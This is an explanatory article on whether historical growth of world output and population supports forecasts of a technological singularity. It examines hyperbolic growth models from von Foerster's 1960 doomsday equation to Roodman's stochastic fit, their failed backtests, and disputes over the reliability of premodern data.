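# Can past economic growth predict a technological singularity?

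## What the forecast claims and how its arithmetic works

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven technical change becomes too fast for the past to be a guide. One of several arguments for the prediction is based on economic history. Ten thousand years ago the world economy took roughly 3,000 years to double. It now doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to figures that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published in 2021. Forecasters who use this argument infer that growth will keep speeding up, as it has for millennia. Because a faster-growing economy reaches its next increase in speed sooner, they expect growth to eventually exceed any limit, at a date they can calculate with the right formula.

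Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, three of which matter for this argument. In mathematics, a formula has a singularity at the point where its value goes to infinity. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "economic singularity" for a boundary after which information technology makes economic growth accelerate sharply, though Nordhaus's tests suggested that it was not near. The technological singularity is the oldest and loosest idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue beyond it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer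 machine, and so on.

Extending a growth curve yields a singularity of the mathematical kind. Getting from there to either of the others takes further argument.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world, adjusted for inflation. It equals population times average income, so it can double through growth in either or both. For most of history, nearly all of its growth came from population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times an average income of $400 a year. By 2019 it had reached $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000.

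A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, so an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23 years. If the rate stays at 3%, every later doubling also takes about 23 years. This is exponential growth. It eventually produces enormous totals, but no date stands out, because the curve has the same shape from any starting point.

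In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The economist Robert Solow was referring to this when he jokingly distinguished a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that does so "before Christmas".

Explosive growth means growth of world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate, with a doubling every two or three years. In Open Philanthropy's comparison, Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Some economists use the word "explosive" more loosely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls any growth faster than exponential "explosive", which could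 include an economy whose growth rate rises slowly over centuries.

### The growth law

The usual formula for the acceleration is

g = s·y^B

where y is output, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the scale. The growth exponent B fixes how strongly the growth rate rises with size. With B = 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. With B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In between, at B = 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. That value is the preferred estimate of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which fits a version of the law, with random shocks added, to twelve thousand years of GWP.

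Two points are enough for a crude estimate of B. On Roodman's figures, output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. A doubling time of 3,000 years means growth of 0.023% a year, so the growth rate has risen about 130-fold, to about 3%. The exponent that turns a 46,000-fold rise in output into a 130-fold rise in the growth rate is log 130 ÷ log 46,000, or about 0.45. A proper fit also uses all the points in between and allows for their errors.

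The date comes from solving the equation. If y₀ and g are output and its growth rate today, then output t years from now is

y = y₀ ÷ (1 − B·g·t)^(1/B)

The bracket shrinks as t increases and reaches zero when t = 1/(B·g), at which point output is infinite. The wait therefore depends only on today's growth rate, g, and the exponent, B. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). With g rounded to 3%, output becomes infinite in 33 years if B = 1 and in 61 years if B = 0.55.

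Output can pass through infinitely many doublings in 61 years because each doubling takes less time than the last. When output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling is shorter by the same factor. At B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, and the next ones take 13, 9, 6 and 4. The total never exceeds 61 years, no matter how many doublings are added, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1.

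At a current growth rate of 3%, the law gives these results:

| Growth exponent B | Next doubling takes | Each doubling, compared with the last | Growth reaches 30% a year in | Output reaches infinity in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | same length | never | never |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 93% as long | 300 years | 333 years |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 68% as long | 55 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 50% as long | 30 years | 33 years |

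The length of the next doubling varies by only six years across these cases, but the date of the singularity varies by three centuries, and if B is zero the singularity never happens. Someone could therefore be nearly right about the economy of the 2040s and still be wrong about the singularity by centuries or more.

In every row where growth accelerates, it reaches 30% a year nine tenths of the way to the date when output becomes infinite. A forecaster can therefore reject infinite output as absurd and still make a startling claim about growth. How startling the claim is depends on B, which determines how large the economy must be before growth becomes explosive. With B = 1, the world economy would be ten times its present size at that point. With B = 0.55 it would be 66 times as large, and with B = 0.1 ten billion times. An exponent of 0.1 still gives a singularity mathematically, but the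 economy would have plenty of time to hit any physical ceiling first.

Roodman's estimates of B for GWP range from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on which years go into the fit. At 3% growth, those two values put the infinity 78 and 53 years ahead. The two-point estimate is more fragile because it depends on a guess about the growth of Stone Age farming villages. The calculation above assumed that the economy of ten thousand years ago doubled in 3,000 years. If it doubled in 1,500 years, the exponent becomes 0.39 and the wait becomes 86 years. If it doubled in 6,000 years, they become 0.52 and 64 years. An error of a factor of two in the guess therefore moves the forecast by about a decade.

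The current growth rate matters just as much, because the wait is inversely proportional to it. If growth stays at 3% for the next ten years, the same calculation in 2036 will again give a wait of 61 years, so the predicted date will be ten years later. The forecast can use either the measured growth rate or the current rate implied by a curve fitted to the long record, and the two may differ. If the curve's rate is twice the measured one, using it halves the predicted wait.

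### Why an infinity on paper is not yet a singularity

Hardly anyone expects output to become infinite. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone who works with such models believes it, and Sandberg found few if any defenders of the idea. The models can still be useful. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process very well, until crowding slows the growth and the curve becomes S-shaped. Ord argues that a hyperbola might likewise track the real path through a huge range of sizes and fail only near the top.

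On this reading, something missing from the formula has to take over before the date when the formula reaches infinity. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". But the formula contains no information about what the new regime would be. Candidates include thinking machines, a gentle levelling-off and collapse.

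The growth law also doesn't include machines. Its only variable is output, and Roodman also fits it to world population, in which case it projects an infinite number of people. A technological singularity has a specific cause, which is that machines take over the work of invention. The curve may be compatible with that cause, but it would look the same if the past acceleration had come entirely from a growing population of farmers and traders.

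The infinity also depends on treating growth as perfectly smooth, with every gain feeding back at once. Ord works out what happens when feedback comes in rounds. If a quantity starts at 2 and grows by its own square each round, it goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if each round takes a year, the quantity is still finite after any number of years, whereas the smooth version of the same rule reaches infinity in finite time. To reach infinity, the rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on fit into two years, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. Real feedback involves building factories, running experiments and training people, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that such delays can shrink towards nothing. Roodman accepts that time lags rule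 out a literal infinity, but adds that output could still become stupendously large.

Even with perfectly smooth feedback, accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. Under the law g = s·y^B, the growth rate rises by a fixed proportion with each doubling of size. If it instead rose by a fixed amount each time, say from 3% to 4% to 5%, growth would still eventually exceed any exponential, but the doubling times would shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so size would never become infinite at a finite date. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred a law of this type because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

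So a technological singularity does not require a mathematical one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date; in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 as Type I, and that of the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge as Type II. Sandberg describes a still milder case, in which machine intelligence improves linearly and eventually passes the human level.

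A technological singularity need not cause an economic one either. Nordhaus observes that computing can improve very fast without necessarily affecting growth in the whole economy, since production also takes labour, energy and materials, and people need things other than electronic output, such as food. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, say AI could also raise the growth rate once, without further acceleration, much as the Industrial Revolution lifted world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. The other possibilities they list are a fall in growth, endless acceleration, and infinite output in finite time, which is the outcome that extending the hyperbola assumes.

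### What the inference needs

To get from the historical record to a dated forecast, four things have to hold:

- The data must be sound. The exponent depends heavily on output and growth in periods for which nobody kept accounts, and small changes in it move the date by decades.
- The curve must be the right one. A law with a fixed exponent, a law without an infinity, a single large step and the lower half of an S-curve can all look like acceleration, and they part company in the future.
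- Whatever made growth speed up must still be at work, or something must take its place. Open Philanthropy's explanation is that more ideas fed more people, who had more ideas, and that this loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier.
- No limit that the formula leaves out may bind first. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy and let growth use them up, output took off as before and then crashed to zero.

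## Forecasts fitted to world population and output since 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit the growth law g = s·y^B to a long historical record. They used population because nobody had yet estimated world output over so long a period, and they calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Later authors extended the record back a million years or more, switched from population to output, and tried other curves. Most of their predicted dates fall in the middle of this century.

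### The 1960 doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They took the estimates from yearbooks, encyclopaedias and demographic studies, and threw out any that looked like a copy of another.

Population models of the time usually had growth slow down as numbers rose, as happens with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. They form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. The curve they fitted was

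N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. In terms of the growth law, B is 1 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the years remaining, and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was 7%.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expressed some confidence in its forecast because the formula fit past population so closely. It calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available at the time, could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper extrapolated only 4% beyond its last data point and put its own accuracy at about ten years. However, the 4% refers to calendar time, while population,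 the quantity being forecast, was extrapolated from 3 billion to infinity. The formula also fails for the distant past. As the paper points out, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The choice of 13 November 2026 seems to have been partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, which does correspond to that day, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so von Foerster and his coauthors must have known that naming a day was absurd. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone could have done the full calculation in the age of the slide rule, and suspects that they first settled on a date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it. If so, von Foerster could have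 moved the date to his birthday with almost no effect on the quality of the fit, though nobody has shown that he did.

The curve was meant seriously, but *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to argue for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level by cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, therefore objects to judging the paper as a forecast at all. Von Foerster's subtitle partly supports Rocha, since it says population will reach infinity only if it grows "as it has grown in the last two millenia". But von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote of predicting doomsday to within ten years, so it is fair to ask how accurate the curve was.

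### What population did next

The formula predicted world population well for three decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The population figures are consistent with both titles. The table compares the formula's value on 1 January with the population series that Roodman uses.

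| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate implied by the formula | Actual growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.6 billion (2019) | 14.4% | 1.1% |

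Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of the formula's forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. In the series used here, the two were about level by then, and which was ahead depends on the population estimate used. The gap between them then grew quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise finds that the formula held only until the 1990s.

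The last two columns show that growth fell behind the formula long before the total did. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate the formula required. The total stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years because population had risen so far above it in the 1960s. In 1987, when population was still "ahead of schedule", as Umpleby's title put it, it was growing at only about two thirds of the required rate. Checking growth rates as well as totals therefore shows much sooner that a hyperbolic forecast is failing.

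The formula predicted 205 billion people on 1 January 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. For one day before doomsday, it predicted more than 60 trillion. Even if doomsday were due in 2032, at the late end of the forecast's margin of error, the same formula would put about 33 billion people on Earth today.

The forecast failed because people began to have fewer children. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. The authors had called for roughly this change, but they could not have predicted it from their equation.

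### Kremer's million-year record

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted the same law to population figures going back a million years. The three oldest figures, starting with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, came from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey. Kremer was mainly interested in an economic explanation, that more people produce more ideas, and he used the fit to test it.

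Kremer's method also differed from that of von Foerster and colleagues, who had fitted a single curve to population over time. As Roodman describes it, Kremer tested whether the population at the start of each interval between two dates could explain the growth rate over that interval, which is a more direct test of the growth law. To avoid needing figures for output, Kremer usually assumed that income per person had stayed at subsistence level. With data ending in 1960, just before birth rates fell, the estimate of B was 1.22, even higher than von Foerster's.

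Roodman fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a newer method and got an exponent, B, of 0.56. Starting from the peak growth rate of 2.1% in 1968, population would become infinite in 39 years with an exponent of 1.22 and in 85 years with an exponent of 0.56. The difference comes partly from the method and partly from the fifty extra years of slowing growth. Roodman's median date for an infinite population is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

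### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can speed up over time without following a single accelerating law. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Each new mode starts small inside the old economy and takes over because it grows faster, much as a small savings account at 5% interest eventually overtakes a large one at 1%.

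Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. One adds four exponential curves together. The other, which Hanson prefers, uses three and lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time with four curves | Largest part of the economy from | Doubling time with three curves | Largest part of the economy from |
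|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions of Hanson's fit missed the data by less than 2% on average. The best hyperbola missed by 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. Some of the difference comes from the number of adjustable values, since four exponentials have eight and a simple hyperbola has three. Even so, Hanson's fit shows that the same record can be described without a formula that reaches infinity.

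In the preferred version of Hanson's model, the move from hunting to farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and the move from farming to industry shortened it by a factor of about 140. Another step of that size would reduce the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the abstract, Hanson describes the new doubling time as "measured in days, not years". The predicted timing of the transition is much less precise. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, and Hanson concluded that a transition within the next century was likely, provided faster modes are possible.

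Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060.

The preferred version implies that growth should by now be moving towards a doubling every six years, but on Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000, slightly longer than the average for the previous half-century. The comparison is loose, because De Long's preferred series includes a generous allowance for better and more varied goods, but growth has certainly not moved towards a six-year doubling. The forecast of a new mode is weaker still, because it is based on only two transitions in human history and a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

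### Johansen and Sornette's change of regime

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, went back to curves that reach infinity and fitted them to world population and De Long's output estimates spanning 2,000 years, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, and other stock indices. All of these had grown faster than exponentially.

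The two physicists found the singularity hard to date because, when a computer chose both the date and the shape of the curve, many different combinations fitted almost equally well. So they first fixed the date by hand, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output, and found that the data looked reasonable with any of them. Free fits, in which the computer chose both, gave 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American stock indices. The free population fit implies a B of about 0.53, close to Roodman's later value and less than half of Kremer's.

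Adding oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches narrowed the estimate to 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. This agreement is less impressive because the oscillations add several adjustable numbers to a fit that was already too flexible to pin down a date. For output, the curve was also fitted to the logarithm of the data, which assumes an even steeper rise than the ordinary growth law does.

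Johansen and Sornette expected a change of regime instead of an infinity, and they thought it might already have begun, because population growth had peaked around 1970. That was 80 years before their critical date, or only 4% early on a record of 2,000 years, and they compared it to the rounding-off that physicists see near critical points in real materials. But the slowdown they took as a possible sign of the new regime was also the reason von Foerster's curve had failed. Continued acceleration would have fitted Johansen and Sornette's curve too, so it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against it.

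*Historical economic growth trends*, a short analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, extrapolates from separate periods in De Long's output series. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implies infinite output sometime between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies it around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies it in the late twentieth century. This spread is a reason to distrust any single date. The dates also lack the steady convergence that von Foerster and colleagues claimed for Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon. AI Impacts also notes that growth fell well behind the long trend during the twentieth century.

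### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman's fit is the most careful of these. It dates from 2020, and Roodman reissued it in May 2026 with the data still ending in 2019. Roodman intended it as an outside view, which is a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the present one. Roodman does not say it should override other kinds of evidence.

Most earlier fits draw a smooth curve and treat every departure from it as noise. In such a fit the Black Death lowers one or two data points and has no effect on anything afterwards. In reality a shock that shrinks the economy should also slow its later growth, if growth depends on size. Roodman therefore built the shocks into the process itself, with mathematics that financial economists use for share prices:

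dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in output Y over a very short time dt. The first term is the growth law from the previous section. The second allows for a steady loss, as when knowledge is forgotten. In the third, dW is a random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root form because it gives an exact formula for the probability of each later level of output, but he concedes that this form may misstate how random history has been.

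Given output at one date, the equation gives a probability distribution for output at the next. A computer then searches for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole observed sequence most likely. In a test on simulated histories, this method's estimates of B scattered less than half as widely around the true value as those from Kremer's method. The preferred data set has 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the oldest get about a third as much weight as the newest.

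With the preferred B of 0.55, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from output in 2019, the chance that the model economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so randomness did not soften the conclusion as Roodman had hoped it might.

Chance affects the outcome far more when the same model is run from 10,000 BCE. In a set of twenty simulated histories, growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When the model is fitted to data starting in 1 million BCE, it implies a 98% chance that early humans' growth would never have taken off.

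Several choices move the date:

- With yearly figures after 1950 in place of one per decade, the median goes from 2047 to 2073. Roodman preferred the sparser data because short-term ups and downs in the yearly figures may bias B downwards.
- With the record extended to 1 million BCE, the median is 2060 with yearly figures after 1950 and 2041 without them.
- Raising or lowering all the old output figures, by more the older they are, gives 2043 or 2050. This covers errors that all run in the same direction; whether the ancient record can show a steady acceleration at all is a separate dispute.

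The law does much worse on income per person. When it is fitted to that series alone, the typical simulated history explodes around 6800 BCE. Income barely moved for thousands of years and then shot up, and an equation with one exponent cannot easily fit both periods.

### The backtest

For 14 dates from 1600 onwards, Roodman refitted the model using only earlier data, simulated thousands of possible futures, and ranked the actual figure among them. If the model were right, the ranks would be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Instead, neighbouring dates tend to have similar ranks. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than earlier history suggested. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also in the top tenth, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier industrial growth. The four figures since 1990 all rank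 low, because growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted.

The growth rates make the recent shortfall easier to see. Roodman's preferred values for s and B imply a growth rate for any given size of economy, which can be set beside what happened:

| Period | Growth implied by the law at the start of the period | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
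| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Output grew faster than the law required in the mid-20th century, fell below the required rate around 1980, and has dropped further behind since. Population followed the same pattern against the 1960 formula, though to a different degree. Its growth has halved, while output growth has held fairly steady.

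The table also shows why the forecast date of 2047 is so near. The model starts from the curve's growth rate, which is about 7% a year at 2019's level of output, so the forecast begins with a jump that has not happened, to more than twice the actual rate. On the curve, output in 2026 would be about 70% to 80% above its 2019 level, whereas seven years of growth at 3% add 23%.

Roodman's model gave a median forecast of 2031 when fitted to data ending in 2000. Adding 19 more years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. The median was 2022 with De Long's output series, also ending in 2000.

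The range of 16 years either way does not account for any of this. It describes how precisely the data determine the median date if the equation is correct, and Roodman states that the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. The figure of 1 in 10^69 also assumes the equation is correct, so it does not estimate the chance that the world will have an explosion. Roodman tested the equation against one alternative, a constant growth rate over the whole twelve thousand years, and decisively rejected the constant rate, but hardly anyone holds that view. The test does not address the serious rivals, which are a short series of separate growth modes, like Hanson's, and an acceleration that ended in the twentieth century.

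## Whether records from before 1800 can show a steady acceleration

A steady acceleration and a short series of jumps could both have produced the modern economy, and they differ mainly in the growth that came before it. If growth has been speeding up since farming began, each long period before 1800 should on average show faster growth than the last. Growth before 1800 could instead have been flat, or have fluctuated without a trend, if the speed-up came in one burst around the Industrial Revolution. Nobody measured the world's output or population at the time, so the evidence consists of estimates scholars made much later.

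### How scholars made the early figures

Roodman assigns each of the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE an income of $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also estimated average income for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500. Roodman fills the gaps between these dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Changes in early output therefore reflect changes in population almost entirely. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population in the series grows 42-fold, while income per person grows by 17%, from $400 to $467.

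Assuming that average income rises and falls with population can give the wrong direction of change. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

De Long (1998) tied income to population even more tightly. In Roodman's reconstruction of the method, average income from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War was $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. De Long applied that relationship back to 1 million BCE, which produced a substantial rise in income between 1 CE and 1000 and a slight further rise by 1500. Maddison's later estimates instead show income falling over the first thousand years and then rising by a quarter.

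The population figures mostly come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses it for all figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) takes its numbers from Kremer, and Roodman uses the atlas up to 1400. Maddison's figures before 1500 also draw heavily on it, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. So when two of these series agree, one has often copied the other. World totals from different authors rarely differ by more than 30%, but De Long remarked of a chart combining eight of them that this similarity doesn't make them correct.

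McEvedy and Jones had evidence for some of their figures, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. They wrote that they had not simply pulled numbers out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often," in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) warned economists against using the atlas at all. Guinnane argues that its figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries, and that anyone who relies on it misses the better estimates historians have made since 1978. HYDE, a database of historical land use, puts the uncertainty in world population at ±25% in 1700, ±75% in 1 CE and ±100% in 10,000 BCE.

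### What one wrong figure can do

In Roodman's series, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. The table shows how fast population grew before and after 1 CE if the 1 CE figure is right, and if it is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The last column gives the growth exponent B of a curve that passes through all three points.

| Population in 1 CE | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time | Yearly growth, 1 CE to 1500 | Doubling time | Growth exponent B |
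|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 million | 0.033% | 2,080 years | 0.091% | 760 years | 0.40 |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 1,850 years | 0.064% | 1,080 years | 0.22 |
| 252 million | 0.041% | 1,670 years | 0.037% | 1,880 years | −0.05 |

With the usual population figure for 1 CE, growth is about 70% faster after that date than before it. If the true population was 252 million, growth slowed slightly. Both alternatives are well within HYDE's margin of 75%. Roodman's check for errors moved all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it can't detect an error at one date relative to the dates around it.

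The starting date matters even more. In the usual figures, population rose only from 4 million to 5 million in the five thousand years before 5000 BCE, then grew much faster. Growth averaged 0.070% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE, and 0.064% a year from then until 1500. So even if every figure is right, growth did not accelerate between 5000 BCE and 1500.

### Garfinkel's case for a single change

Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is the most thorough critique of the early record. This long, informal review drew replies from several people who had worked on the question. It tests Kremer's claim that over most of history the population growth rate was proportional to population size, which is the growth law with B = 1.

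Garfinkel first traced where the data came from. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. There are seven estimates, from 4 million to 100 million people, and Roodman's series begins with the same seven.

Garfinkel fitted the growth law to the figures anyway, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one by one. B was not reliably above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, there was again no evidence of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

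Including the Industrial Revolution makes B clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would do the same. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. The growth rate changes only once, yet a fit to the whole record gives a positive B. A positive B over twelve thousand years therefore shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, which everyone accepts, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration was steady.

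Archaeology offers a check that does not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to find the age of human remains, charcoal and other deposits. After they correct for the loss of older material, periods with more deposits probably had more people. Garfinkel looked at published graphs of these deposits over time for several regions. Most had a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the archaeologists often linked to the start of intensive farming in the region. After the burst, population was often flat or falling. Over the few thousand years around each burst, average population growth was about as fast as in the usual estimates for 1 CE to 1500. If that is right, populations had already grown as fast as they did in the Middle Ages.

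This evidence has weaknesses too. Garfinkel read the results off graphs without statistical analysis, and gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts are useless for this question. Garfinkel had also used genetic estimates, but largely accepted a commenter's objection that they measure how many people left descendants, a number that can fall while the total population rises, as when a tribe with better farming wipes out and replaces its neighbours.

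Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and that nobody really knows how fast the premodern world grew.

Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, took Maddison's figures as they stand and reached the opposite conclusion. Nielsen plots one divided by population. If B = 1, the points should fall along a straight line, and from 1000 CE onwards they roughly do, with no bend around 1800. Nielsen therefore says there was no take-off to explain. But the line implies a population of only 115 million in 1 CE, far below the usual estimates, and Nielsen treats that date as part of a separate slowdown between 500 BCE and 500 CE. That leaves the estimate for 1000 CE as the only one before 1500 that supports the line. It also means that a thousand-year slowdown in population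 growth interrupted the supposedly steady acceleration.

### Christiano on simplicity and the later data

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the population of 1 CE would remove the evidence for acceleration in the surrounding period, and that the real error could easily be larger. But figures that unreliable can't be evidence against acceleration either. Christiano thought that without them, people should rely on whatever they had good reason to believe beforehand and on the evidence from other periods.

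Christiano thinks that, before looking at the data, continuous acceleration is more likely than three separate exponential eras. The growth law needs only one exponent and one scale for all of history, whereas three eras need three growth rates and two dates for the switches between them, which makes a good fit less impressive. Christiano also thinks people take the three eras seriously only because of the traditional belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. That belief rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

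Garfinkel replied that there are better reasons to expect a break. Nomadic foragers can't build up capital as farmers can. Farming economies were limited by their reliance on plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, for nearly all their energy, and fossil fuels lifted that limit. Modern countries also show that growth can change speed for reasons other than size. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea because of its institutions. As far as Garfinkel could tell, most prominent economic historians regard the Industrial Revolution as this sort of break. It began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made hardly any technical progress.

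The length of the list did not persuade Christiano. He argued that if many separate things hold growth back, it is hard to see why they would all change at once, and if they change at different times, growth accelerates gradually. Garfinkel answered that they evidently did change within a few centuries, and that one change may have set off another. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

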